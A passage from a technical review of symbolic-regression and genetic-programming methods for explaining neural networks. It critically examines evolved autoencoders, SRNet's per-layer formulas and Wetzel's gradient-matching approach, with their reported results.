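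The errors ranged from 0.056 in the worst combination to 0.0024 in the best. Part of that difference comes from population size, but even among populations of 25, the best combination had a tenth of the error of the worst, though it needed about twice as many evaluations. All the searches used the same operators and depth limit, so good formulas were available to every search, but most didn't find them. Similarly, when a search for a formula that matches an activation gives a poor result, there may be no short formula, or the search may have missed it.

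The populations also lost variety. Within 40 generations, about half of the autoencoders in a population were duplicates, so the program spent much of its time rescoring candidates.

McDermott, whose design Ruberto and colleagues summarise, evolved two linear programs, one as the encoder and one as the decoder. A linear program here is a list of instructions rather than a tree. Each program returns several values, so different outputs can share intermediate steps.

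Ruberto and colleagues dropped the separate encoder and decoder. Their evolved function takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness as a weighted sum of partial models. Each partial model comes from its own run of the search, which tries to fit the error left by earlier runs. For a new image, the program recomputes only the weights, which serve as the code. With two partial models, the rebuilt digits look like clouds of dust in roughly the right shape, and details appear as the number of models rises to 25.

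This removes the problem of alignment but makes the method less simple. Ruberto and colleagues trained 50 such functions for each of the ten digits and averaged their outputs. With 25 partial models in each function, that would be 1,250 evolved models for a single digit. They show the reconstructions but give no error figures. The encoder also becomes a fitting procedure instead of a formula, so a reader could see what each number in the code adds to the picture but would have no formula for the number itself.

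Another experiment in Rodríguez Coayahuitl's thesis kept the layered structure of a neural network, but replaced each artificial neuron with an expression tree and trained the whole by evolution. The trees evolved towards structures that resembled artificial neurons. Rodríguez Coayahuitl considers this the most important result of the thesis and concludes that importing parts of deep learning into genetic programming may be a mistaken approach. If evolution rebuilds the neurons inside a network-shaped structure, the formulas are no easier to understand than the neurons they replaced.

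### Evolving formulas to match a neural encoder

A trained neural encoder can supply the code in advance. Uriot, Alderliesten and colleagues (2022), in *On genetic programming representations and fitness functions for interpretable dimensionality reduction*, compared this approach with evolving both halves. They first trained a neural autoencoder, the teacher, and then evolved one formula for each number in its latent code. For n data points and a code of k numbers, the fitness is

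F_AE = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ (lⱼ(xᵢ) − mⱼ(xᵢ))²,

where lⱼ(xᵢ) is the activation of the teacher's j-th latent unit for data point xᵢ, and mⱼ(xᵢ) is the output of the j-th formula. This is an activation-matching error, averaged over the whole code.

For comparison, they also evolved complete autoencoders with the fitness

F_GP = (1/np) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̂ᵢⱼ)²,

where p is the number of features in the data, xᵢⱼ is the j-th feature of data point xᵢ, and x̂ᵢⱼ is the value that the evolved decoder returns for it. This is an input reconstruction error.

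The teacher makes the search much easier. Its code stays fixed during evolution, so no decoder has to adapt to changing formulas. Each formula has its own target, so improving one can't make another worse. F_AE also needs fewer trees. F_GP requires one decoder tree for every feature, and Uriot and colleagues note that it scales badly for this reason. On Libras Movement, their dataset with the most features (90), F_GP has to evolve 92 trees at once for a code of two numbers, while F_AE evolves only two.

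Both versions of the search used a population of 1,000 for 100 generations. Neither fitness function penalises length, so only the maximum depth of seven limited the size of the trees, which could hold up to 255 nodes. The only operators were addition, subtraction and multiplication, so every formula is a polynomial. When Uriot and colleagues added a cosine and a logarithm, the results were significantly worse. A larger set of operators can express more, but it also leaves more formulas to search.

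They ran each method 30 times on five public datasets: Libras Movement, Segmentation (19 features), Ionosphere (34), German Credit (24) and Telescope (10). One baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the few directions along which the data vary most. The mean reconstruction errors on held-out data were as follows.

| Dataset | Code size | PCA | F_AE | F_GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
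| Segmentation | 2 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Ionosphere | 2 | 1.27 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| German Credit | 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Libras Movement | 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Telescope | 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Segmentation | 3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Ionosphere | 3 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| German Credit | 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Libras Movement | 3 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Telescope | 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

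Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which on Segmentation was between 0.06 and 0.11. The formulas that imitate the teacher have lower error than PCA in four of the ten rows, higher error in five and the same error in one. So the evolved formulas are about as accurate as PCA, which is linear, and their nonlinear terms add little accuracy.

Their advantage is that they are short. PCA gives every feature a coefficient in every number of the code, which for Libras Movement with a code of two means 180 coefficients. These are the best formulas that Uriot and colleagues found with F_AE for the same task, judged by reconstruction error:

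x₀ − x₂₀x₈₆ + x₇ and x₁₆x₅₃ + x₂₉ + x₅₉.

They use eight of the 90 features. For Segmentation, the best F_AE formulas were −x₁₀ − x₁₂ + x₁₈ − x₆ and x₁₂x₅, and the best F_GP formulas were x₁₁ + x₈ and x₂² + x₆. All of these formulas have far fewer nodes than the 255 that the depth limit allows.

The two pairs for Segmentation have only x₆ in common. This is possible because features in real data often overlap, so different selections can preserve similar information. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that a formula is the one right description, even of the data.

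The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. Uriot and colleagues trained a classifier on the compressed data as well. When Segmentation was compressed to two numbers, both evolved encoders reached an average accuracy per class of 0.77, against 0.67 for PCA. Locally linear embedding, a nonlinear method that tries to preserve the relations between neighbouring points, had the best accuracy, 0.82, but the worst reconstruction error on that dataset, 1.01. Reconstruction error gives every feature equal weight, while a classifier may need only a few features.

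### Whether the formulas explain the teacher

The F_AE formulas are fitted to a trained network's activations, which makes them candidate explanations of that network. The published results don't show how good these explanations are, because Uriot and colleagues report the reconstruction error and classification accuracy but not the final value of F_AE. Even that value would be hard to interpret without the variance of the teacher's code.

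The reconstruction errors can't substitute for a replacement test, which would use the teacher's own decoder. Uriot and colleagues applied the evolved encoder to held-out data and trained a new neural decoder on its output. They did this for every method in the comparison, which is a sensible way to measure how much information each code keeps, but a newly trained decoder can hide disagreement between the formulas and the teacher. The published results also omit the teacher's own reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost when formulas replace the network.

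Uriot and colleagues count it as a drawback that a formula can't succeed if its teacher performs badly. That is a drawback for compression, but a formula meant to explain the teacher should reproduce its faults. If a neural encoder doesn't use an important feature, a faithful formula won't use it either, and a formula that rebuilds the data better than the network does is not an accurate description of the network.

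If the teacher is an encoder made of ReLU units, a formula that matches it well on held-out data could still be very wrong on inputs far from that data. Such an encoder is piecewise linear, so far from the data its output grows only in proportion to the input. A polynomial such as x₁₂x₅ becomes a hundred times larger when both features become ten times larger.

Different search settings might produce closer matches. Uriot and colleagues cite work suggesting that genetic programming needs populations of tens of thousands, and they mention variants that tune a formula's constants, as PySR does. Their own search drew constants at random. A neural encoder has many fitted weights, so tuning constants could matter more when a formula must match a neural teacher than when it only has to produce a usable code.

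### Evolving the encoder and keeping a neural decoder

Schofield, Slyfield and Lensen (2023), in *A Genetic Programming Encoder for Increasing Autoencoder Interpretability*, evolve only the encoder. Their method, GPE-AE, has one tree for each number in the code and a neural network as the decoder. They consider this sufficient for interpretable compression because the encoder's formulas show how the original features relate to the code, which is hard to see in an ordinary autoencoder. The method also avoids evolving a decoder tree for every feature.

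A neural decoder can hide complexity that would otherwise appear in the formulas. Suppose every data point has the form (x, sin(5x)). The encoder can be the single node x, and the decoder has to compute the sine. An evolved decoder would show the sine in a formula, but with a neural decoder the reader learns only that the code keeps x, not how the other feature depends on it. The length of the encoder's formulas is then a poor guide to how simple the data are.

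In any design of this kind, the decoder needs training. A decoder trained on the code t will wrongly decode the equally good code 2t, so a candidate's score depends partly on which decoder it is paired with. Training a new decoder for every candidate would be fair, but a search as large as the one Uriot and colleagues ran, with 1,000 candidates in each of 100 generations, would need about 100,000 training runs. Sharing one decoder among all candidates takes much less compute, but it favours formulas that resemble the ones the decoder has already been trained on.

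Schofield and colleagues found GPE-AE competitive with conventional autoencoders and with an evolved method that has no autoencoder structure. They also assessed how well its codes work for plotting data, a common reason for compressing it, and drew insights about the data from the encoders' formulas.

In GPE-AE the formula is the encoder, so it describes the encoder's computation exactly. Someone who is free to choose a model can therefore avoid the problem of faithfulness for the encoder, though the decoder remains as opaque as before. GPE-AE does not explain what the latent units of an already trained autoencoder compute. Its success is evidence that a readable code of comparable quality exists for the data, but a neural encoder may use a different one.

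Evolving an encoder to work with the frozen decoder of an existing autoencoder would come closer to explaining that autoencoder. The reconstruction error would then be a replacement test, and the search could use it as its fitness. But if the decoder did not use one of the latent units, every formula for that unit would give the same reconstruction error, and a length penalty would reduce the formula to a constant.

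## SRNet: one formula for each layer of a small network

Uriot and colleagues gave every number in an autoencoder's code its own formula. SRNet, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2022, covers an entire network with far fewer formulas, one for each hidden layer and one for the output. The search compares these formulas with the trained network's activations, so SRNet is meant to explain the network rather than the data.

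### Recording, evolving and fitting

SRNet first runs the trained network on a set of inputs and records the activations of every layer. It then approximates hᵢ, the vector of activations in layer i, by

hᵢˢ = wᵢ · fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁ˢ) + bᵢ.

Here fᵢ is an evolved formula that returns a single number, and wᵢ and bᵢ are vectors with one entry per unit. If a layer has three units, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = (0, 1, 0), then f = 0.4 gives the activations 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The superscript s marks values that come from the formulas instead of the network. The first formula takes the network's input, and each later one takes the approximated activations of the previous layer.

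SRNet uses Cartesian genetic programming, a variant of genetic programming that stores a formula as a grid of small operations instead of a tree, with a few integers describing each operation. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the code 0012 means "apply function 0, which is addition, to values 0 and 1, and call the result value 2". If values 0 and 1 are the inputs x₀ and x₁, value 2 is x₀ + x₁. A second operation could multiply value 2 by itself, giving (x₀ + x₁)². As a tree, this formula has seven nodes because x₀ + x₁ appears twice, but the grid needs only two operations. Mutation changes one integer to another valid one. For example, changing one input of the second operation from value 2 to value 0 gives (x₀ + x₁)·x₀.

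The search keeps one parent, makes many mutated copies of it without crossover, and picks the next parent from the results. This is known as a (1 + λ) strategy, where λ is the number of copies, not the penalty for each node.

When f is fixed, finding w and b for a hidden layer is a linear regression of each unit's activation on f. SRNet solves this regression with the Newton–Raphson method, which uses the slope and curvature of the error. For large layers, it switches to L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature and needs less memory.

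Each candidate contains a formula for every layer, and SRNet selects the best formulas one layer at a time. It keeps the first-layer formula with the lowest error, feeds its output to every candidate's second-layer formula, keeps the best of those, and so on. The selected formulas form the new parent. This is quick, but it can discard important information early. If the best first-layer formula ignores an input that the output depends on, later formulas can't recover that input.

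The fitness of a complete set of formulas for a network with N hidden layers is

fitness = (1/N) Σ L(hᵢ, hᵢˢ) + Lₒ(y, yˢ),

where L is the mean squared error of a hidden layer and Lₒ is the error of the output. For regression Lₒ is also a mean squared error. For classification it is the cross-entropy, which is large when the formulas give a low probability to the right class. In one of the published examples the two hidden layers have errors of 0.0534 and 0.0014 and the output has an error of 0.0688, so the fitness is 0.0274 + 0.0688 = 0.0962. The output counts as much as all the hidden layers together.

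With no length term, only the grid limits a formula's size. The grid has ten rows and ten columns for each layer, but this is a loose limit because a formula can use the same result more than once. If every column multiplied the previous result by itself, ten operations would produce a formula with 2,047 nodes when written as a tree.

### A layer as a straight line

Because f returns one number, every unit in an approximated layer is a linear function of that number. As f changes, the vector of activations moves along a straight line, however many units the layer has and however complicated f is. The formula can't reproduce a real layer in which two units respond to different inputs, so that one can rise while the other stays still.

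The accuracy lost by restricting the explanation to a line depends on the layer. If two units' activations vary independently and by the same amount, the best line captures half of their total variance. With 100 such units, it captures 1%. The units of a trained network are usually correlated, so the real loss is smaller, and PCA can measure it exactly. The best line is the first principal component, so the variance in all the other directions is a lower bound on SRNet's error for any choice of f. Luo and colleagues don't report this bound, so it is hard to tell whether a poor match comes from the search or from the form of the explanation.

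The limit also affects later layers, because the second layer's formula takes only points on the first layer's line as input. Everything after the first layer therefore depends on the network's input only through the single number f₀(x). Two inputs with the same f₀ get the same approximated activations in every layer and the same output.

The formulas for the "adult" dataset, a set of 48,842 census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, show what this looks like in practice. The network has two hidden layers of 100 units. For the first layer SRNet found

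f₀ = −x₆ + x₇ + x₉,

which Luo and colleagues identify as relationship, race and capital gain. All 100 units are therefore multiples of this sum plus a constant. The formula for the second layer is simply unit 85 of the first, and the output formula is unit 41 of the second layer divided by unit 31.

On this evidence, unit 85 has no special role. Every unit in the approximated layer is a linear function of the same sum, so SRNet could have used almost any other unit and adjusted w and b to get identical results. The second layer's 100 activations are also linear functions of −x₆ + x₇ + x₉, so SRNet approximates the two hidden layers, with 200 units in total, using one formula for each.

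SymTorch, from Tan and colleagues, avoids this restriction by fitting a separate formula to each unit, but it would need 100 formulas here. SRNet's explanation of a layer is short partly because its form cannot express most of the functions a layer can compute.

### Twelve regression networks

Luo and colleagues trained 12 networks on data from known functions, six of which are standard tests for symbolic regression and six of which come from physics. The networks had two or three hidden layers of three to five sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. The researchers ran SRNet 30 times on each network, with 200 candidates and up to 5,000 generations. These are six of the results.

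| Network trained on | First-layer formula | Hidden-layer errors | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin(x) + sin(x + x²) | sin(0.26x + sin(sin(x)) − 0.068) | 0.0007, 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 2 sin(x) cos(y) | a multiple of sin(x) and a tiny multiple of y | 0.0534, 0.0014 | 0.0688 |
| 3 + 2.13 ln(x), ignoring the sign of x | √(x²) ln(x²) / (x + 1.20) | 0.0326, 0.0104 | 0.2000 |
| two fractions in x⁴ and y⁴ | −sin(0.24x + sin(0.23y)) | 0.0386, 0.0036, 0.0003 | 0.0132 |
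| relativistic mass | cos(0.67v/c + ln(m₀)) | 0.0064, 0.0104 | 0.0963 |
| force between two charges | ln(q₁q₂ / (εr^1.5)) | 0.0096, 0.0002 | 0.0015 |

All the hidden-layer errors are below 0.1, which is a lenient threshold for activations between 0 and 1. If a unit's activations were spread evenly over that range, a formula that always returned 0.5 would have a mean squared error of 0.083. Luo and colleagues nevertheless take the low errors to mean that the formulas represent what each layer computes. The average error can also be low when a formula is far off on some inputs. For one input to the network trained on 2 sin(x) cos(y), the second layer's activations were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and the formula gave 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, a mean squared error of 0.06, which is over 40 times the layer's average.

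The output errors are just as hard to compare without the variance. The output error is 0.0015 for the force between two charges and 0.0688 for 2 sin(x) cos(y), but over the sampled ranges the force has a variance of about 0.008, while 2 sin(x) cos(y) has a variance of about 0.79. If the networks roughly learned their targets, the formulas miss nearly a fifth of the variance in the force and about a tenth of the variance in 2 sin(x) cos(y). The output error was above 1 on two of the 12 networks.

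The complete formula for the network trained on 2 sin(x) cos(y) is short enough to check by hand:

1.69 sin(x) − 0.01y + 0.0021.

The formula barely depends on the second input, y. Its coefficient 1.69 is close to 1.683, which is twice the average of cos(y) over the training range from −1 to 1, so the formula in effect replaces cos(y) with its average. At x = 1 and y = 1, the formula gives 1.41, while the original function gives 0.91. At y = 3, outside the training range, their values have opposite signs.

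Luo and colleagues suggest using this formula to diagnose the network. If the network fails on some input, they say, the difference between its output and the formula's would show how far the network is from the real model. But the formula itself is off by half a unit at x = 1 and y = 1, so a network that correctly returned 0.91 there would look wrong. Oddly, the formula is closer to the original function than to the network it was meant to explain. Averaged evenly over the training range, its mean squared distance from 2 sin(x) cos(y) is about 0.02, less than a third of its reported distance from the network's output.

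The force between two charges should suit SRNet better, because it depends on a single quantity, q₁q₂/(εr²), which one number per layer can represent. The search found the right variables and correctly placed each in the numerator or denominator, but it gave the distance r an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2. The network may have learned a weaker dependence on distance, or the search may have stopped at a nearby formula. Raising q₁q₂ from 1 to 8 and r from 1 to 4 leaves SRNet's quantity unchanged but halves the true force, so running the network on both inputs would show which exponent describes the network better. Luo and colleagues don't report such a check.

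The logarithm example contains a worse error. Its first-layer formula divides by x + 1.20, so it grows without limit as x approaches −1.20, which is well inside the training range of −50 to 50. A sigmoid unit's output is always bounded. With 200 inputs spread over that range, about one every half unit, there could easily have been none close enough to −1.20 to expose the error during the search. The error would also be hard to see in the complete formula's output, which stays bounded because the outermost function is a sine.

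Luo and colleagues compared SRNet with two local methods, LIME and MAPLE, which fit a separate simple model around each input. In their plots, SRNet followed most of the networks closely within the training range. It was smoother than LIME and closer to the networks than MAPLE. Over a range five times as large, LIME was closest to the networks, while SRNet tended towards the function that had generated the data. Luo and colleagues count this as better extrapolation. It may be better for recovering the function, but it makes SRNet less faithful to the network. LIME also had an easier task, since it can query the network at the new inputs and fit new models there, while SRNet has to predict the network's outputs.

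### Classifiers with hundreds of units

The five classifiers were much larger, with two or three hidden layers of 100 to 200 units. For these Luo and colleagues didn't use the original data to fit the formulas, because they considered its points too sparse to show where the network switches from one class to another. They drew random points from the range of the training data and kept those nearest to the decision boundary, as measured by

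d(x) = Σₖ |pₖ(x) − 1/C|,

where C is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. A point where the network is completely undecided has d = 0. For the adult dataset they kept 1,000 points. The accuracies on test points were as follows.

| Dataset | LIME | MAPLE | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 71.3% | 92.1% | 100% |
| AIDS | 90.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Mushrooms | 93.8% | 98.2% | 75.6% |
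| Breast | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Car | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures must measure agreement with the network's own classes, because nobody can predict perfectly from a census record who earns over $50,000. They don't measure how often a formula agrees with the network on ordinary records. The test is harder than usual because a small error near the boundary is enough to change the class. But it leaves out the confident predictions that a classifier makes most of the time, and its random points can combine features that never occur together in real records.

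The perfect score on the adult dataset is less informative than it appears. Writing s for −x₆ + x₇ + x₉, SRNet's score for a high income is

−14.16 − (0.42 − 0.00043s) / (0.489 + 0.0025s).

For any s above −5, the score for a high income stays between about −15 and −14. The score for a low income starts from 14.57 and varies only through a rescaled version of the same fraction. Softmax, which turns these scores into probabilities, converts a gap of 28 into a probability of less than one in a trillion for a high income. So the formula seems to predict a low income for everyone. It can agree with the network at every sampled point only if the network also put all of those points in the low-income class. The sampling method allows this, because the points with the lowest d may all lie on one side of the boundary.

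A constant would then have scored 100% too. The formula's answer hardly depends on relationship, race or capital gain, although Luo and colleagues conclude from the formulas that the classification depends only on these three features. The equal coefficients are also suspicious because, unless the features were rescaled first, they give one dollar of capital gain the same weight as a step from one race category to the next.

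On the mushroom dataset, which has 22 features, SRNet's formula isn't constant, and it does badly. It reduces to one linear rule, predicting class 0 whenever

x₁₀ + x₂₀ − x₈ − x₉ > 2.3.

These features are stalk root, population, gill colour and stalk shape, all categories coded as numbers. Luo and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to sampling, since 1,000 points are very sparse in 22 dimensions. But sparse data should mainly hurt accuracy on new points, and SRNet reached only 75.8% on the points used to fit it. All 30 runs ended with the same accuracy, so bad luck in the search is an unlikely cause. More plausibly, a single sum can't represent the information the network uses to separate the classes, though the published results don't settle this.

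SRNet does have a harder task than its rivals in this comparison, because it tries to capture the model's entire decision process with one formula for all inputs, while LIME and MAPLE can use a new model for each point. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024), a survey, notes that local approximations rarely capture that whole process. The methods don't differ on the breast and car datasets. On the others, SRNet clearly loses on one, nearly ties on one with only 50 records, and wins on one where a constant could match its result.

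### How composition undoes brevity

To get from the input to the output in one expression, a reader has to substitute each layer's formula into the next. The network trained on two fractions in x⁴ and y⁴ shows how quickly this grows. Writing a, b, c and d for units 0 to 3 of the preceding layer, its four formulas are

- first layer: −sin(0.24x + sin(0.23y))
- second layer: b · c² · sin(b)
- third layer: a(d − c)
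- output: d/a − 0.99.

Together the formulas have 27 nodes. But the output formula uses the third layer twice, the third uses the second three times, and the second uses the first three times. The complete expression therefore contains 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 copies of the first formula and, with each layer's weights and constants included, has about 320 nodes. Luo and colleagues wrote "Too long" in their table and moved the expression to an appendix. If every formula uses the previous layer k times, each additional layer multiplies the number of copies by k.

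A complete formula that fits on one line can still be longer than the function the network was trained on. The function sin(x) + sin(x + x²) has nine nodes if x² is written as x·x, but SRNet's complete formula for it has 25, with six sines and cosines nested inside one another. Although this formula has the lowest errors of the six examples, most readers would learn very little from it. The short complete formulas come from cases such as the mushroom classifier, where every layer's formula is linear, so substituting them into one another gives a single sum.

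Part of the growth comes only from notation. Each approximated layer carries a single number, so a reader can name that number and keep the explanation as four short lines. However, nobody knows what the named numbers represent, which is also true of the entries of a latent code.

### Later work

*Refining Neural Network with Symbolic Regression* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with SRNet, uses Cartesian genetic programming to make networks smaller. It replaces one module of a network with an evolved formula, then fine-tunes the remaining modules. In tests on fully connected and convolutional networks, this reduced the number of parameters while keeping or improving accuracy, and compared well with pruning and with training a smaller network to imitate the original. Working on one module at a time avoids the long chain of substitutions. As with SymTorch's retraining,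 though, accuracy measured after fine-tuning is little evidence that the formula is faithful to the module it replaced.

*Accelerating Graph-based Tracking Tasks with Symbolic Regression* (2024) applies a similar procedure to a physics network with several blocks. It uses PySR to find a formula for each block separately, then replaces the blocks one at a time, starting with the one nearest the input. After each replacement, the rest of the network is retrained to adapt to the formulas already in place. SRNet also lets later parts adapt to earlier ones, because each formula is fitted with the previous formula's output as its input. A low error in a late layer may therefore mean that its formula corrects an earlier formula's mistakes, which the real layer never has to do.

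Another response is to change the network before explaining it. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) adds a training penalty for outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly. When the penalty's strength was tuned for each problem, the formulas' R² (the share of variance they account for) was on average 120% higher than with ordinary distillation, and the networks predicted as well as before. This suggests that networks are hard to explain partly because they are more irregular than they need to be. The method can't be used to explain a network that someone else has already trained.

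Wetzel (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, arguing that a formula can replicate a network's output without capturing the features the network uses to produce it. SRNet was designed to address part of this problem by scoring how well its formulas match the hidden layers as well as the output. But a layer can encode a quantity in a distorted form, and a formula that matches the layer's activations then reproduces the distortion too, so the reader has to separate the quantity from the distortion.

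## Formulas for a neuron that encodes a quantity in distorted form

Suppose a unit with inputs x and y has activation tanh(g/5), where g = x² + y². The activation depends only on the distance from the origin, so g, which has seven nodes, is the natural description of what the unit encodes. A search that minimises the error in matching the activation has to describe the tanh as well. This takes 10 nodes if tanh is among the operators. With only arithmetic and exponentials, the obvious equivalent is 1 − 2/(exp(0.4g) + 1), which has 16 nodes.

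The distortion in a trained network is rarely a standard named function. Wetzel writes a classifier's output as sigmoid(φ(g(x))), where g is a quantity that a short formula can express and φ is a one-to-one function produced by all the weights together. Training does not particularly favour a simple φ. If the task is to separate points with g below 1 from points with g above 1, the last unit can compute g − 1, g³ − 1 or some irregular curve that crosses zero at g = 1. A search that matches activations under a length penalty may even leave out part of g to fit such a curve.

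### Comparing directions instead of values

Wetzel's method removes φ by changing what the search scores a formula against. Two functions f and g contain the same information if f(x) = φ(g(x)) for some one-to-one φ, because each value then determines the other. Such functions have the same level sets, where a level set is all the inputs at which a function has a particular value. For g = x² + y², the level sets are circles around the origin, and tanh(g/5) changes the number assigned to each circle but not the circles themselves. By this standard, the evolved code t and the network's code tanh(3t) from the earlier autoencoder example are equivalent, although the activation-matching error between them is large.

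Looking for a suitable φ for every candidate would be slow, so Wetzel compares gradients. The gradient of a function is the vector of its slopes along each input. It points in the direction in which the function rises fastest, at right angles to the level set. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) ∇g(x).

At any point φ′ is a single number, so it scales the gradient without turning it, except that a negative φ′ reverses it. Dividing each gradient by its length therefore removes the effect of φ. At the point (1, 2), for example, g has the gradient (2, 4) and tanh(g/5) has the gradient (0.168, 0.336). Dividing each by its length gives (0.447, 0.894) for both.

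In practice, Wetzel first trains a classifier and removes the final sigmoid, which leaves the function f. The next step is to compute the gradient of f at each data point and normalise it. Wetzel discards points where the classifier's probability is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999, because the sigmoid is almost flat there and suppresses the gradient information. Finally, a modified version of PySR's search program evolves formulas. For each candidate T it computes the normalised gradient of T at the same points and scores

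loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖ − ∇T(xᵢ)/‖∇T(xᵢ)‖‖².

This equals 2 minus twice the average cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 0 if they always point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. For the unit tanh(g/5) at the point (1, 2), the loss is 0.4 for the formula xy, about 0.1 for x + y, and zero for x² + y².

The loss can't distinguish formulas with the same level sets, such as 3(x² + y²) + 7 and exp(x² + y²), so the search has to choose among them by length. The penalty per node is also easier to set with this loss than in ordinary activation matching, because the loss ranges from 0 to 4 regardless of the activation's scale.

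The formula −x² − y² has the worst possible loss, although it contains the same information as x² + y². The search can fix this by adding a minus sign. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) had already matched gradients to find formulas for data, using a neural network as an intermediate step. Their score uses the absolute value of the cosine so that the sign doesn't matter.

### When parallel gradients are not enough

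Gradients are useful only if the network is smooth. A network of ReLU units is made of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. Sigmoid and tanh units cause numerical problems where they level off. Wetzel recommends building the hidden layers from ELU units, a smoothed version of the ReLU, so the method suits networks designed for it better than existing ones. Normalising the gradients also gives as much weight to nearly flat regions, where small irregularities in the network can determine the gradient's direction, as to steep ones.

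Wetzel also offers a proof that, conversely, parallel gradients imply a one-to-one φ if the data fill a connected region without holes. The converse can fail where the gradient is zero. Suppose a unit's activation doesn't depend on y and equals x² for negative x and 2x² for positive x. Its gradient is parallel to that of x² everywhere, and both are zero at x = 0. But the activation is 1 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1, while x² is 1 at both. The formula x² would have zero loss and would wrongly suggest that the activation is the same at both inputs. Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, acknowledge that a match may hold only piece by piece, though they did not see this happen in their experiments.

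### Six classifiers

Wetzel tested the method on six artificial datasets of 10,000 points, each divided into two classes by a known formula. The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and more than a million weights. The search could build formulas of up to 30 nodes using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine and exponential.

| Quantity that separates the classes | Threshold | Closest formula found |
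|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² | 1 | x₁² + 2x₂² |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² | 5 | 0.712x₁ + x₂ |
| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | 1 | x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ | 1 | exp(x₁ − x₂) − 3.125x₃, after rescaling |
| x₁ exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) | 0.2 | x₁ exp(−0.479(x₂² + x₃²)) |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) | 1 | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

Wetzel counts four of these as exact in form and the second and sixth as good approximations. The second replaces a quadratic with a linear formula, 0.712x₁ + x₂. Squaring and rescaling this formula gives x₁² + 2.81x₁x₂ + 1.97x₂², which is close to the original. (Wetzel prints a minus sign before 0.712x₁, but only a plus sign leads to this result.) When x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the first component of the true gradient is always between 0.67 and 0.75 times the second, so the linear formula's constant gradient direction fits closely. At (−1, −1) the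 true gradient points the opposite way. Squaring gives the same result for a number and its negative, so the linear formula can replace the quadratic only on one side of the line 0.712x₁ + x₂ = 0.

The sixth result is harder to judge. Wetzel suggests that the search failed to find the division and used the approximation 1/(1 + x) ≈ 1 − x instead. But a ratio equals 1 exactly when the difference between its numerator and denominator is 0, so the formula still gives the boundary between the classes perfectly. The ratio and the difference behave differently only away from the boundary. For example, 4 and 2 have the same ratio as 40 and 20, but their differences are 2 and 20. The network was trained only to put points on the correct side of the boundary, so it may well encode something closer to the difference, in which case the formula describes it more faithfully than the true ratio would.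 Computing the true ratio's loss against the network's gradients, and comparing it with the loss of the difference, would help to settle this.

Wetzel asks, but does not answer, why a unit should encode g far from the boundary when inputs that the network already classifies correctly have so little influence on training. The four exact forms show that a unit often does encode g there, at least for the points that remained after the cut-off.

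For comparison, Wetzel ran the same search directly on the class labels, without a network. It found the exact boundary for the first, third and fourth datasets and nothing meaningful for the other three. Gradients give the search much more information, because a direction in six dimensions contains five independent numbers and a label is only a yes or no. The search on labels must also use nodes to represent the threshold. On the three datasets where it succeeded, the right formula can be found from the data alone, so finding it through the network is weaker evidence about what the network computes.

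In the search on gradients, the closest match was usually at the steepest drop in error on the Pareto front, which is roughly where PySR's score would be highest. But for the fifth dataset, the correct formula was in a flat part of the front, where someone who didn't know the answer could easily have missed it.

### Conserved quantities in a single unit

Hidden units are a more natural target for the method than the output of a classifier. Patel and Wetzel applied it to Siamese networks, which run identical copies of one network on different observations and compare their activations to determine whether the observations belong together. Each copy ends in a single unit, and to match observations correctly, that unit has to compute a quantity that is the same for both, such as the energy of a moving particle at two different times.

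In an earlier study, *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of network and fitted the raw activation. They trained the network to recognise whether two observers moving relative to each other had recorded the same event. In special relativity, such observers disagree about the time t and the position (x, y, z) but agree about the spacetime interval, −t² + x² + y² + z². A 15-term quadratic polynomial fitted to the unit accounted for 99% of the variance on test data. The coefficients of the four squared terms were all about 88 in magnitude and had the right signs. Apart from a constant of −60, no other coefficient exceeded 2.5 in magnitude. Wetzel and colleagues dropped the small terms and read off the interval.

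This worked because φ happened to be close to a straight line over most of the data. Patel and Wetzel suspect that the literature over-represents such cases, because the usual methods fail on strongly distorted encodings and those failures go unpublished. Most of the encodings were nonlinear in their own 12 experiments, which covered properties of matrices as well as energy, angular momentum and the spacetime interval. They report that every formula they retrieved matched the correct one, in some cases approximately. For one potential energy, the search returned exp(x·x) instead of a polynomial that agrees with it up to the fourth power of x.

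Two features of the procedure make these results a weaker test of explanation. First, Patel and Wetzel picked the formula on each Pareto front that most closely resembled the known answer, which is impossible when the quantity is unknown. Second, some networks had learned only a polynomial approximation of the expected quantity. The polynomial was the faithful formula for those networks, but Patel and Wetzel instead sampled the training data from a wider range, which produced different networks.

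### When one unit mixes several quantities

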